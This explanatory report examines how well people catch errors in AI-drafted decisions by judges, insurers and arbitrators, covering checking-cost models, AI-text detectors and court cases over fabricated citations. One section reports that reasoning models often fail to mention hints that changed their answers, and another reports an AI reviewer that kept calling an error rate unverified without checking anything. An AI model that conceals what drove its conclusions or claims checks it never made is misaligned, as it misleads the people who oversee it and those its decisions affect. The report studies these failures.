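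Experiments on judges have mostly not measured whether they catch the AI's errors. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to receive an AI assistant with training in its use, the assistant with general training, or general training alone. In districts with a typical share of judges who had the assistant and the specific training, courts resolved 6.3% more cases, and appeals fell slightly. The judges' opinions were also slightly better written on the researchers' measures. These results are encouraging, but we can't tell from the appeal rate how many of the assistant's mistakes the judges caught, for the reasons given in the previous section.

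In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviews research on bail and sentencing and finds that AI aids have had at most modest effects on judges' decisions, and that much is still unknown about how judges respond to AI advice. A small effect could mean that judges reject bad advice or that they ignore good advice.

### When is checking worth the reviewer's time?

Some missed errors may be the result of a sensible calculation, at least from the reviewer's side. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, compares the time a check takes with the time a missed error costs later. Let *q* be the share of AI drafts that contain an error, *C* the cost of a full check and *L* the cost of a missed error. If a full check finds every error, it pays when:

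*q* × *L* > *C*, or *q* > *C* / *L*

In Lijo's example, a brief contains nine figures that take three minutes each to check, so *C* is 27 minutes. A missed error wastes ten hours, or 600 minutes. The threshold error rate is therefore 27/600, or 4.5%. If 2% of drafts are wrong, skipping the check wastes an average of 12 minutes per draft, less than the 27 minutes it saves. If 10% are wrong, skipping it wastes an average of 60 minutes.

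But whoever saves 27 minutes by skipping the check may not bear the 600-minute loss from a wrong refusal. Suppose an insurer bears that loss only when the patient appeals, and one wrongly refused patient in ten does so. The insurer's expected loss per wrong refusal falls to 60 minutes, and its threshold for checking rises to 27/60, or 45%. It could save time by skipping the check even if the AI got four refusals in ten wrong, though patients would lose as much as before.

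A reviewer can also stop partway through. Lijo models checking as a search in which the chance of finding an existing error within *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−*V*/5). Finding an error takes five minutes on average, and the reviewer is most likely to find it in the early minutes. The reviewer should stop when another minute of looking is expected to save less than a minute of later trouble. If an error takes ten minutes to fix now and causes 600 minutes of trouble if missed, the reviewer should stop when the chance of an undiscovered error has fallen to 5/(600 − 10), or 0.85%.

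| AI drafts with an error | Best checking time | Detection rate | Drafts that go out wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 97% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0% | 0.5% |

In this model, improving the AI from 30% errors to 1% saves the reviewer time, but just as many wrong drafts go out. The best detection rate falls steeply as the AI improves, so a low detection rate doesn't prove reviewers are careless. This defense is weaker for the physicians, because four of their 18 drafts were wrong. They may have believed errors were rarer, or checked less because no real patient was at risk.

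Misjudging the AI's error rate can lead to large losses. If 10% of drafts are wrong but the reviewer thinks only 1% are, they check each draft for 0.8 minutes instead of 12.3, and the share that goes out wrong rises from 0.85% to 8.5%. After subtracting the time saved, the loss is about 33 minutes per draft, even though anyone timing the reviewer would see an improvement.

Lijo tested parts of this on AI reviewers, and states that the results are not direct evidence about people. An AI model checked briefs containing figures from company filings, with the 27-minute and 600-minute values in its instructions. When Lijo truthfully told it that 2% of drafts were wrong, it checked nothing in three out of four reviews. At 5% it checked every line in 54% of reviews, and from 10% upwards it always did. It therefore switched from mostly not checking to checking every line near the 4.5% threshold,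 but it rarely made the partial checks that are best under the search model.

Lijo also told the reviewer that 3% of drafts were wrong when the true rate was 30%. The reviewer then checked nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. No brief did when the reviewer knew the true rate. It corrected the figure whenever it looked at a line that exposed the error, so wrong figures went out only when it had not looked at such a line.

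People show a similar pattern, though the cause is less clear. Dell'Acqua and colleagues deliberately chose a task that the AI model GPT-4 handled badly and gave it to consultants. According to Lijo, consultants without AI were right 84.5% of the time and took 37.7 minutes. Those with GPT-4 and some instruction in using it were right 60.0% of the time and took 26.2 minutes. They may have trusted the AI too much, or they may have seen little reason to check its work because a wrong answer in the experiment had few consequences for them. Lijo notes that we can't distinguish between these explanations from the published data.

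### What might raise the detection rate

Reviewers can decide before they see the AI's answer. The teaching experts did this, and planted errors rarely moved their scores in the wrong direction. But Dong and colleagues had no comparison group that saw the AI's scores first, so the order may not explain this result. They cite a 2021 paper by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which reported that "cognitive forcing functions", features that make people think before they accept an AI's answer, can reduce over-reliance.

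Some judges already decide first. Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, sometimes decides a case and then has AI draft the ruling, in an area of law the judge knows well, according to Minnesota Lawyer (2026). This keeps the AI's draft from suggesting the outcome. But the draft can still contain invented facts or citations, and the judge loses the check that the Quebec judge described, in which writing the reasons exposes a wrong first impression. Deciding first is also slower. An insurer that bought AI to spare its reviewers a 130-page file would lose much of the time saved if they had to read the file first.

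Links to sources make checking faster. In the cost model, if links cut a full check from 27 minutes to nine, the AI error rate above which checking is worthwhile falls from 4.5% to 1.5%. Worledge and colleagues cite experiments in which free-form explanations made people rely more on wrong recommendations, and others in which explanations that pointed to evidence reduced that reliance. They also describe a study of 206 law students by Nielsen and colleagues, in which highlighting passages in legal complaints cut the students' time by 30% without a measured loss of quality. AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

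Links let a reviewer check what a summary says, but not find what it leaves out. Mrs Hallam's reviewer could have clicked on every sentence without reaching the nurse's note. A checklist might have helped, because the reviewer would have had to answer a question such as "who can help the patient at home?" even if the summary didn't cover it. Both groups of law students used a checklist, which Worledge and colleagues think may be one reason why even the unaided students rejected more defective cases than the court had.

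The students could also spend up to ten minutes on a difficult case, which is more time than the court's attorneys have. With the assistant, the students spent about 37 seconds on each requirement, or a little over four minutes for all seven, which is close to the time the attorneys have. The researchers have not tested a shorter limit, but they expect that it might hurt unaided reviewers more than reviewers with the assistant, which would make the assistant look better.

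Warnings look less promising. Dong and colleagues told their experts to verify and not copy, and the experts still missed more than half of the planted errors. The HR and banking professionals followed the discriminatory AI despite an explicit warning. Neither experiment had an unwarned group, so the warnings may have helped a little. Lijo's AI reviewer was instructed to treat the stated error rate as unverified, but it often repeated that the figure was unverified without checking anything.

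If reviewers weigh the effort of checking against the stakes, making them answer for missed errors should lead them to check more. Lijo cites an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people did weigh the two. But much depends on whom the reviewer answers to. In follow-up interviews and workshops, Gaudeul and colleagues found that professionals put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. A reviewer who answers only to an insurer has little reason to look hard for errors that save the insurer money.

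The professionals also said that they got no feedback on whether their decisions, or the AI's, had turned out to be right. Without feedback, reviewers have to guess the AI's error rate when deciding whether to check its work. Lijo calculates that an institution would need to examine about 67 drafts and find no errors to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 4.5%.

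## Can anyone tell that AI wrote the reasons?

When sign-off review misses an AI's error, the next person who might notice it is the recipient of the decision, who usually has only the stated reasons to go on. It matters more whether those reasons are wrong, and whether they produced the outcome, than whether AI wrote them, though a recipient who finds them suspicious may ask about AI.

Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. A reviewer at Mrs Hallam's insurer could read the whole file, reach a sound decision and ask a language model to tidy the letter. AI would have written the prose, but the reasons would be correct and genuine. Another reviewer could accept the predicted discharge date without opening the file, then type two sentences about medical necessity by hand. A perfect AI detector would classify that letter as human-written, although the reasons in it played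 no part in the refusal.

### How well readers and software recognise AI text

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid nine people to sort press articles into human-written and AI-generated. The four who rarely or never wrote with AI did about as well as chance, yet they were almost as confident as the five who often did. The four tended to treat a neutral tone as a sign of AI, which would be a poor guide to denial letters because people write those in a neutral tone too. The five frequent users did far better, and their majority vote was wrong on only one of 300 articles. But one of them caught only five of 30 articles by a newer model.

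Knowing the subject doesn't seem to help people spot AI text as much as knowing AI writing does. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of detection experiments, includes one in which university lecturers did only slightly better than chance at telling whether AI wrote academic texts. Reviewers of research proposals did somewhat better in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026).

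The best software now detects AI writing much better than most people do. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on scholarly abstracts. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, simply asked general-purpose AI models who wrote each document and compared them with a newer version of Pangram. One of the authors works for the company that makes Pangram.

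| Reader or tool | Texts | AI texts flagged | Human texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four people who rarely write with AI | Press articles | 57% | 52% |
| Five people who often do | Press articles | 93% | 4% |
| 63 lecturers | Academic excerpts | 57% | 36% |
| Four reviewers | Research proposals | 79% | 28% |
| GPTZero | Abstracts | 85% | 0% |
| Pangram 3.2 | Abstracts | 97% | 0% |
| Pangram 4.1 | Essays, news, fiction and others | 97% | 0 of 9,687 |
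| Gemini 4 Carbon, a Google model | Essays, news, fiction and others | 97% | 1 of 9,687 |

The third column is the true positive rate and the fourth is the false positive rate. None of these tests used arbitral awards, dismissal letters or insurance denials. The AI texts they used were written entirely by AI, whereas many official letters probably mix human and AI writing.

AI-edited text is harder to classify. When Karr and colleagues had an AI model polish human abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% of the rewritten older abstracts and 80% of the newer ones, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. The leading general-purpose models tested by Desai and colleagues detected AI prose in 77% to 81% of documents where a person had supplied the ideas. Detectors miss most smaller edits. In *SnapJudge* (2026), detectors set to flag at most one human text in 1,000 caught no more than about 6% of passages in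 which AI had polished a tenth of the sentences. If AI had supplied only the sentence about Mrs Hallam climbing the stairs, a detector would probably have missed it.

Making a detector more sensitive also makes it wrongly flag more human writing. Detectors often label a text "mixed" or report low confidence, and *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that counting all such results as AI raised GPTZero's false positive rate about tenfold. Karr and colleagues found that texts with long words and academic vocabulary tended to score higher, and both are common in official letters. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, describes an older test in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of English essays by non-native speakers. Today's best detectors are much more accurate, but it would be worth testing them on letters by managers who write in a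 second language before relying on them in a dismissal case.

Someone who wants to hide AI use can also run the text through a "humanizer", software that rewrites it to evade detection. After Karr and colleagues did this, the two detectors flagged fewer than 4% of the AI-written abstracts. A detector is therefore more likely to flag a letter from a manager who openly had AI polish it than one from a manager who tried to hide the AI use.

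Detection is even harder when AI chose the outcome and a person wrote the explanation. Desai and colleagues' tests included stories that people had written in their own words from an AI's ideas. The best model recognised the ideas as AI's in 98% of these stories, but another leading model did so in only 30%. A two-paragraph refusal offers far less to judge by than a story, which has a plot and a moral.

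### How many flagged decisions would be human-written?

When AI use is rare, most flags for AI use can be mistaken, as with reviewers' objections to AI drafts. Suppose an arbitration provider issued 10,000 decisions and AI wrote 200 (2%) of them.

| Check | AI-written decisions flagged | Human-written decisions flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader who rarely writes with AI | 114 | 5,096 | 98% |
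| Reader who often does | 186 | 392 | 68% |
| Software with a 1% false positive rate | 194 | 98 | 34% |
| Software with a 0.01% false positive rate | 194 | 1 | Under 1% |

If *p* is the share of decisions that AI wrote, *t* the true positive rate and *f* the false positive rate, the last column is:

(1 − *p*)*f* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

In both software rows, the detector catches the same number of AI-written decisions, but a losing party could rely on a flag only in the second. The 0.01% rate comes from essays, news and similar texts, and nobody knows whether it holds for awards. The provider could find out by running the detector on its awards from before ChatGPT's release in 2022. The admissions study checked its detectors on old essays this way.

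If AI wrote half of the 10,000 decisions, only 4% of the experienced reader's flags would be wrong. But the losing party would then have good reason to suspect AI even without a flag, and would still not know whether the award was sound.

### Why invented cases gave AI away

People have mostly discovered AI use in rulings through fabricated citations. A reader can check a citation without knowing how AI writes, and if the cited case doesn't exist, whoever signed the ruling can't have read it. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that one public tracker lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations (content that AI made up), 1,264 of them from 2026.

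The High Court of South Africa's *FJL v TGO* (2026) may contain the most careful judicial discussion of such evidence. A divorced father wanted to move two children from a private school to a cheaper one. An acting (temporary) judge ordered that they stay at the private school while the father pursued an appeal, and the father challenged that order before three judges. Shortly before the hearing, his lawyers filed a list of discrepancies in the acting judge's ruling. The mother's lawyers agreed that the list was accurate, and a senior law librarian and a court researcher confirmed it.

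Judge Opperman refers to 11 discrepancies, although the table in the judgment lists 12. Several were real cases cited with the wrong reference. Some quotations contained passages from other cases. The acting judge had cited one case that did not exist, "Lubbe v Volkswagon SA", in five paragraphs. The ruling also attributed some of the references to the mother's junior lawyer, who had supplied none of the incorrect ones.

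Opperman thought AI was "the most plausible explanation", certainly for the Lubbe case, but made no finding that the acting judge had used it. Opperman wrote that asking the acting judge about it privately would have been improper, and that the explanation was a matter for the professional body. *The right to a human judge*, by the South African law firm Webber Wentzel, adds that judges' deliberations are confidential and no rule provides for disclosing how a judge drafted a ruling. Opperman would have found a breach of the constitutional right to a fair hearing if the evidence had shown that a machine was the true decision-maker, but the father had no obvious way to get that evidence.

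All three judges still thought the outcome was right. Two upheld the order and declined to discuss AI. Opperman reconsidered the question using real authorities and agreed with the result. The children therefore stayed at their school, although the reasons were wrong in places and nobody established who or what wrote them.

India's Supreme Court is stricter. In a July 2026 ruling that Opperman quotes, it held that courts must set aside a decision that relies on invented precedents, even if those precedents didn't affect the outcome. This rule is easier to apply, because nobody has to prove how a judge reached the decision. It also discourages careless use of AI. But in *FJL* it would have cancelled, during the school year, an order that three judges thought correct.

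### Who noticed the errors in the US orders?

The defendants' lawyers pointed out the errors in both orders that US federal judges withdrew in July 2025. In Mississippi, the state attorney general's office, which represented the defendants, filed a motion listing the inaccuracies, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*. Judge Wingate replaced the order three days after issuing it. In New Jersey, the defence wrote to Judge Neals 22 days after the opinion. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Judge Withdraws Opinion* (2025) quotes the letter, which listed numerous false quotations and three cases whose outcomes the opinion had misstated. Lawyers in a parallel case had already raised the same problems.

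Both judges had software for checking citations, but the drafts had not been checked with it. The judges did not confirm AI's role until October, after Senator Grassley wrote to them. Wingate (2025) said the clerk had used Perplexity, and Neals (2025) said the intern had used ChatGPT. The lawyers had not needed this information to find the errors.

In October 2026 a federal appeals court vacated an injunction that Wingate had issued in the Mississippi case and reassigned the case (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*).

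### What happens when the citations are all real?

Fabricated citations can appear only in reasons that cite something, as awards and court rulings often do with cases. A dismissal letter is more likely to refer to witness interviews that the worker may never have seen, and a platform's notice may name only the rule that a post broke. An AI error in those documents may be an invented fact or a reason that doesn't fit the case, and often only the recipient can recognise it.

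The clue will probably also become rarer, but more slowly than one might expect. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) found that rates of invented legal citations had not fallen consistently across successive GPT models. Research tools that retrieve real documents before answering reduce the problem but don't solve it. *Commit or Abstain?* cites an earlier test in which these tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of legal queries, compared with at least 58% for general-purpose models.

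A program that looks up every citation could remove nonexistent cases before anyone outside sees the draft. That would be an improvement, but the program might accept a real case that doesn't support the argument, and it wouldn't notice that the nurse's note was missing from Mrs Hallam's summary. An invented case also gives the losing party a reason to check everything else. Without it, a badly reasoned award may look entirely respectable. After the Quebec court set aside the award in *ARIHQ*, Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asked how anyone would detect overreliance on AI without such obvious errors.

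### Do the stated reasons match what produced the outcome?

Researchers can test an AI's explanation by changing one thing in the input and seeing whether the answer changes. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Both models date from early 2025.

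Explanations can also include reasons that made little difference to the verdict. When Desai and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 whether a person had written a text, its explanations sometimes cited a date from before language models were common as proof that the text was human. The researchers changed every year in 190 dated documents to 2026. Opus 5.5 changed at most four of its 190 verdicts on either the prose or the ideas, no more than when they reran the same prompt. The dates therefore seem to have had little influence on its verdicts. They had more influence on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a weaker model, which changed 29 of its verdicts on the ideas from human to AI.

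In these experiments, the models were at least explaining their own answers. The model that drafted Mrs Hallam's letter had to explain a different tool's refusal. It could search the summary for facts that supported a refusal, but it had no access to the reasons for the predicted date. If the insurer had asked for an approval letter, the same model could probably have written a convincing one from the same file.

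Asking for reasons can still improve a decision if the outcome is undecided. Desai and colleagues found that asking models for observations and evidence along with their verdicts made the verdicts more accurate. One model's accuracy at recognising human ideas in AI-written prose rose by more than ten percentage points. This fits the Quebec judge's view that writing reasons can expose a wrong first impression. But the insurer had already chosen the discharge date when the model began the letter, so writing reasons could only make the refusal sound better.

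People rationalise too, but an insurer can rerun its prediction tool to check a stated reason, which nobody can do with a human reviewer's thoughts. The insurer could change Mrs Hallam's mobility scores, the reason stated in the letter, and see whether the discharge date moved. If it didn't, the explanation in the letter was wrong. Mrs Hallam can't run this test herself because she has neither the tool nor the exact inputs.

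### Disclosure, source links and saved drafts

The simplest remedy is to require decision-makers to say when they use AI. Where researchers have studied voluntary disclosure, compliance has been poor. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) found that writers of British and Swedish parliamentary texts consistently failed to disclose AI use, despite strong recommendations to do so. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) found much the same in the press. Bans don't guarantee compliance either. According to Judge Neals, the New Jersey intern broke both his rule and the law school's. He had given his rule only verbally, and has since put it in writing.

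Detection software is better suited to estimating how common undisclosed AI use is than to accusing one author. If researchers know a tool's error rates, they can correct an estimate based on thousands of texts without classifying every text correctly. The cost is also low, at about $27 per 1,000 documents for one of the general-purpose models that Desai and colleagues tested. But different tools can give different estimates. In the newspaper study, of the 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI, GPTZero classed 108 as human. Outsiders would also need the texts, and they rarely have access to awards or dismissal letters.

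Readers may learn little from even an honest disclosure. "AI helped prepare this letter" could describe a spelling correction or a refusal that no person considered. Several new rules for lawyers therefore focus on accuracy instead. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that the State Bar of California has proposed making lawyers verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate, and that Texas has proposed a similar duty for anyone who signs a court filing.

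Source links make that kind of checking easier. Similarly, Wingate now requires staff to print every cited case and attach it to the final draft. These measures only help if somebody reads the sources. In October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. A link also can't show that the cited passage influenced the decision.

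Saved drafts and prompts are the best available evidence on that question. The prompt for Mrs Hallam's letter would show that the refusal had been decided before the model began writing, and a record of the prediction tool's inputs would let someone rerun the tool. Such records would also be fairer to people wrongly suspected of using AI. Karr and colleagues recommend drafting history over detector scores for this reason, though they were writing about students.

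Getting the records is harder. Judges can claim that their deliberations are confidential. An insurer or employer may have to hand over documents in a lawsuit, as a court ordered in *Lokken*, the case about nH Predict. But few people will sue over two weeks in a rehabilitation hospital. *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude* (Milo, 2026) mentions a US court that ordered the disclosure of prompts an expert had used to select documents.

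There is little evidence on how many private institutions keep such records, or how complete the records are. An institution can save everything that passes through its own AI system and still miss what an employee pastes into a chatbot on a personal account.

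## What happens when an arbitrator relies on AI?

The losing party in an arbitration is better placed than most people to notice an AI error, because it knows the file, often has a lawyer and receives the full award. But getting a court to correct the error is much harder than noticing it.

### How often courts refuse to uphold an award

The US Federal Arbitration Act lets courts vacate an award only for the few grave defects listed in the first section, and other countries have similar limits. In England, a party can challenge an award for a serious irregularity that caused substantial injustice, according to *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI*, by the law firm Mayer Brown. English law also allows appeals on points of law, but the parties to most international commercial arbitrations in London have waived that right. French judges can annul an award if the arbitrator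 did not carry out the task the parties set or denied them a fair hearing.

Arbitration specialists often estimate that courts give effect to about 90% of international awards. In *Challenging and Enforcing International Arbitral Awards in U.S. Federal Courts*, Drahozal, Childress and colleagues (2024) argue that earlier tests of this figure relied on legal databases that leave out many cases. They went through federal court dockets instead and found 960 petitions, filed from 2011 to 2019, to confirm, enforce or vacate an international award. Parties settled or withdrew 226 of them, and courts partly confirmed seven awards. The researchers' summary, *Do National Courts Really Give Effect to 90% of All International Arbitral Awards?* (Wolters Kluwer), gives the share of the remaining 727 petitions in which the award failed.

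| | All awards | US seat | Seat elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contested petitions, statutory or treaty grounds only | 5.7% | 3.3% | 10.8% |
| All petitions, statutory or treaty grounds only | 3.3% | 1.9% | 5.7% |
| Contested petitions, including procedural grounds | 14.6% | 7.3% | 26.9% |
| All petitions, including procedural grounds | 8.0% | 4.1% | 14.3% |

The losing party contested 383 of the 727 petitions, and 5.7% of the contested petitions is about 22 awards. The lower two rows also include petitions that failed for procedural reasons, such as the court lacking jurisdiction over the losing party.

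These percentages don't measure how often arbitrators are wrong. A loser who pays without going to court isn't counted, and a court that finds a plain mistake of fact will normally uphold the award anyway. The 5.7% figure is therefore possible whether arbitrators are nearly always right or often wrong. The study also leaves out domestic awards and state courts, so it doesn't cover most disputes between, say, a homeowner and a builder.

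### Five invented sources in Quebec

According to Mayer Brown, *ARIHQ* is the first publicly reported case in which a court annulled an award because of AI-generated reasoning. Centre de santé Osman, a care provider, had agreed in 2019 to house adults for a Montreal health authority, but the first resident did not arrive until July 2022. Osman wanted about C$1,225,000 for the time its beds were available before then. The authority refused in 2021. ARIHQ, the association that represents such providers, sent a formal notice of disagreement nearly three years later, although the contract allowed only 90 days.

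In August 2025, after a half-day hearing, the sole arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, dismissed the claim as too late. He did not decide whether the authority owed the money.

Quebec law forbids people to agree on their own limitation period, the time allowed for bringing a legal claim. Jeanniot ruled that the 90-day deadline was a different and valid kind of clause, citing an article, three court decisions and an earlier arbitral award, none of which existed. The reference numbers of the court decisions led to unrelated rulings, which Osman filed as exhibits. Quebec's legal information society confirmed that the arbitral award did not exist. A real ruling with a similar number concerned a 30-day limit in the Labour Code, so it could not support Jeanniot's statement that an arbitrator had accepted a 30-day limit set by contract.

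The health authority argued that, without an expert witness, the court should not conclude that Jeanniot had used AI or that the sources were fictitious. The Quebec Superior Court disagreed. Civil cases need proof only on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not), and the reference numbers had already shown that the court decisions were missing. The five sources were also the only legal authorities Jeanniot relied on in his own reasoning, as the award's other references appeared in his summaries of the parties' arguments. Judge Sheehan inferred that Jeanniot had delegated his authority.

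Jeanniot has given a different account, which is not in the judgment. He told Global Arbitration Review that he wrote the award himself and then asked a legal AI tool for more authorities, "without any intention of altering the substance of the reasoning", and he admitted that he did not check what it supplied. If this is true, the AI only added authorities to a decision he had already made. That is quite possible, because the dismissal rested mainly on a deadline in the contract. Dated drafts would be the obvious way to test his account. Mayer Brown advises arbitrators to keep a record of how they use AI, partly for their own protection.

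### Why the court annulled an award that may have been right

Osman and ARIHQ first argued that the 90-day deadline was contrary to public policy. Sheehan rejected this because, even if Jeanniot had made an error of law, that would not be a reason to annul the award. The judge also cited a real Court of Appeal ruling that upheld a similar clause, which gave a contractor 120 days to notify a claim. So Jeanniot may have reached the correct result, and he could have cited a real case about a similar clause.

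Their second argument succeeded because it concerned how Jeanniot had produced the award. A Quebec court can annul an award if the arbitrator did not follow the agreed procedure. The parties had chosen Jeanniot from a list of ten, and Sheehan reasoned that they were entitled to a decision by the person they chose. An arbitrator may use clerks, research assistants or a reliable AI tool, but must remain responsible for the reasons.

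A trivial breach of procedure is not enough to set aside an award. The court has to weigh what kind of breach it was, whether it damaged the integrity of the process, and how far it affected the award. Sheehan concluded that this breach had probably had a significant effect, since a party could reasonably believe that Jeanniot would have reconsidered if he had looked the cases up. The judge added that an award might stand if the arbitrator made only minimal use of AI or used it on a less important issue.

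Sheehan also noted that a court with wider powers might uphold a decision despite such a breach, if the decision itself contained no error. The South African judges in *FJL* did much the same when they upheld an order that cited an invented case. Because the Quebec court could not review the merits, it cancelled an award whose result may have been right, and it would have had to uphold a wrong one if Jeanniot had reached it without help. This distinction is defensible because people who give up their right to appeal are relying on one person's judgment, and they lose what they bargained for if that person doesn't exercise it. But the court can protect parties against AI errors only if they can prove delegation, and few losing parties will have evidence as strong as the five nonexistent sources in this case.

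The same facts might have led to a different result in England, where, Mayer Brown notes, a challenger must show that the arbitrator might well have decided differently without the irregularity. A party that fails to object to an opponent's invented case during the arbitration can also lose the right to complain about it later, because it could have checked the citation in minutes. That rule would not apply if the invented case first appeared in the award.

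### A challenge that relied on ChatGPT's opinion

James LaPaglia, a customer and small developer on Valve's gaming platform Steam, lost an arbitration over alleged anticompetitive practices. He asked a federal court in California to vacate the award, arguing that the arbitrator had handed the decision to AI. The evidence was mostly circumstantial. Reynolds reports in *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award* that the arbitrator issued a 29-page award 15 days after the final written arguments, over the Christmas holidays. LaPaglia said the arbitrator had mentioned using ChatGPT for writing and wanting to finish before a trip.

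The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourced His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* quotes the petition at length. The petition also listed statements in the award that neither side had put in evidence, including one that the gaming platform Roblox had succeeded with "horror elements". A law clerk for LaPaglia's lawyer pasted the paragraph containing that statement into ChatGPT, which answered that the paragraph's awkward phrasing and repetition suggested AI had written it.

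Valve replied that this was no evidence of AI use. It added that an arbitrator had recently sanctioned LaPaglia's lawyer in the arbitration for a letter full of citations that AI had fabricated. The petition itself attributed a quotation to an 1853 case that did not contain it. In December 2025 the judge dismissed the petition because the dispute did not involve more than $75,000, as federal courts require for this type of case. She did not rule on the arbitrator's alleged use of AI.

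ChatGPT's opinion deserves very little weight, since nobody had measured how often it wrongly attributes awards to AI. The statements from outside the record are more serious, whoever wrote them, because LaPaglia had no chance to dispute them. But if he had complained only that the award contained false statements, Valve could have answered that courts don't correct mistakes of fact. He had a better chance if he could show that a machine had replaced the arbitrator. Other losing parties have the same incentive to allege AI authorship when their real complaint is that the award is wrong.

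### Copied reasoning without AI

Even without AI, arbitrators can produce fluent reasons that don't fit the case. Skrine's *Singapore Court of Appeal sets aside Arbitral Award due to Extensive Copying* describes one example, *DJP v DJO*, in which a consortium working on a rail project in India claimed extra payment from the company that managed the freight network. The consortium won, but the tribunal had used awards from two parallel arbitrations as templates and changed the text so that it appeared to address the new case. The Singapore Court of Appeal (2025) upheld a ruling that set the award aside.

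The tribunal had copied 212 of the award's 451 paragraphs, or 47%. RF Arbitration's *Singapore Court of Appeal* reports that the copying led the tribunal to use the wrong contract terms. The presiding arbitrator had also presided over the two earlier cases, but the other two members had not sat in them. According to Arbitration Law Monthly's *Rules of natural justice*, the court found three faults: an appearance of bias, material that the parties had no chance to address, and unequal treatment of the other two arbitrators. The law firm Rajah & Tann Asia notes that not all copying would be unfair in this way.

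A language model that drafts from an old award could make the same mistake, but it would be harder to prove. The losing company could compare the three awards because it had been a party to all three arbitrations. A company involved in only one would probably never have seen the other two. When a model composes new text, there may also be no original to compare it with.

### What if the citations are real and the file is misread?

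Suppose a roofer claims $60,000 for extra work. The contract requires the owner to approve extras in writing, and the owner's site manager did so in an email on page 212 of the file. The arbitrator asks a language model for a summary, which states that the owner never gave written approval. The arbitrator then writes a clear award that cites three real cases on approval clauses, applies them correctly and rejects the claim.

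An outsider would see nothing wrong with the award, because it gets the law right and its one false sentence looks like any other finding of fact. The roofer would spot the mistake immediately but would have no reason to suspect AI, since tired people also overlook emails. A US court would probably treat it as a mistake of fact. The arbitrator did not refuse to hear the evidence, since the email was in the file all along. A Quebec court would want proof that the arbitrator had delegated the decision, and an overlooked email doesn't prove that.

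The formula for appeals in the second section shows how little such a loser can expect from the courts. Suppose that losing parties notice 90% of these mistakes and go to court over half of the ones they notice. Suppose also, generously, that they win as often as other challengers did on statutory or treaty grounds in contested US-seated cases, which is 3.3% of the time:

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.033 ≈ 0.015

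The courts would correct about 1.5% of the mistakes. Even if every loser noticed every mistake, they would correct under 2%. Patients in the earlier insurer example noticed far fewer mistakes, but the insurer's appeals caught 27% of wrong refusals because the reviewer could reconsider the facts.

### How many arbitrators use AI?

AI's errors in reading case files matter more if arbitrators often use it for that. *Generative AI and the National Academy of Arbitrators* (Katz and Gough, 2025) reports a late-2024 survey of 219 academy members, who handle workplace disputes. Thirteen percent said they had used generative AI for some aspect of their work as neutrals. When another question listed tools such as ChatGPT by name, 17% reported using at least one.

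| Use in arbitration | Share of AI users |
|---|---|
| Searching documents such as transcripts or evidence | 46% |
| Summarising briefs or case law | 33% |
| Researching earlier awards or decisions | 29% |
| Editing decisions | 21% |
| Drafting standard parts of decisions | 17% |
| Drafting the actual decision | 4% |
| Reviewing cited cases | 4% |

The percentages fit a group of about 24 people, so 4% is probably one arbitrator, but the ranking of uses is still informative. Hardly anyone reported letting AI write the decision, the use that most worries courts and legislators. The most common uses were searching and summarising, where a tool can leave out the roofer's email without anyone noticing.

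The true rate of use may be higher than the survey suggests. The reported rate differed by four percentage points when the same people were asked in different words, and some may not count AI features built into legal research software. Many also had strong views about how arbitrators should behave. Of the 136 who described their first reaction to using AI at work, 28% rejected it outright, with comments such as "I would never use it – never." Colleagues who do use it may be reluctant to admit it, even in a survey. But Academy members who are interested in AI may have been keener to respond, which would make the survey overstate use.

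The survey is also two years old, and its respondents included people close to retirement, so it is a poor guide to what commercial arbitrators do now. Nor can a survey show whether people use AI well. By his own account, Jeanniot could have answered truthfully that he used AI for research and not to draft the decision.

### The AI arbitrator, step by step

The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator is unusual because both sides know about the AI from the start. At its launch in November 2025, AAA-ICDR (2025), the association together with its international division, limited the tool to construction disputes with two parties and no live witnesses. Both sides have to opt in. If the roofer and the owner did so, their case would go through these steps:

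1. Each side submits its arguments and documents, and the AI sets out its understanding of them.
2. Both sides check that account and correct it.
3. The AI assesses the merits of each claim, recommends an outcome and drafts an award.
4. A human arbitrator reviews the reasoning, revises the draft if necessary and signs it.

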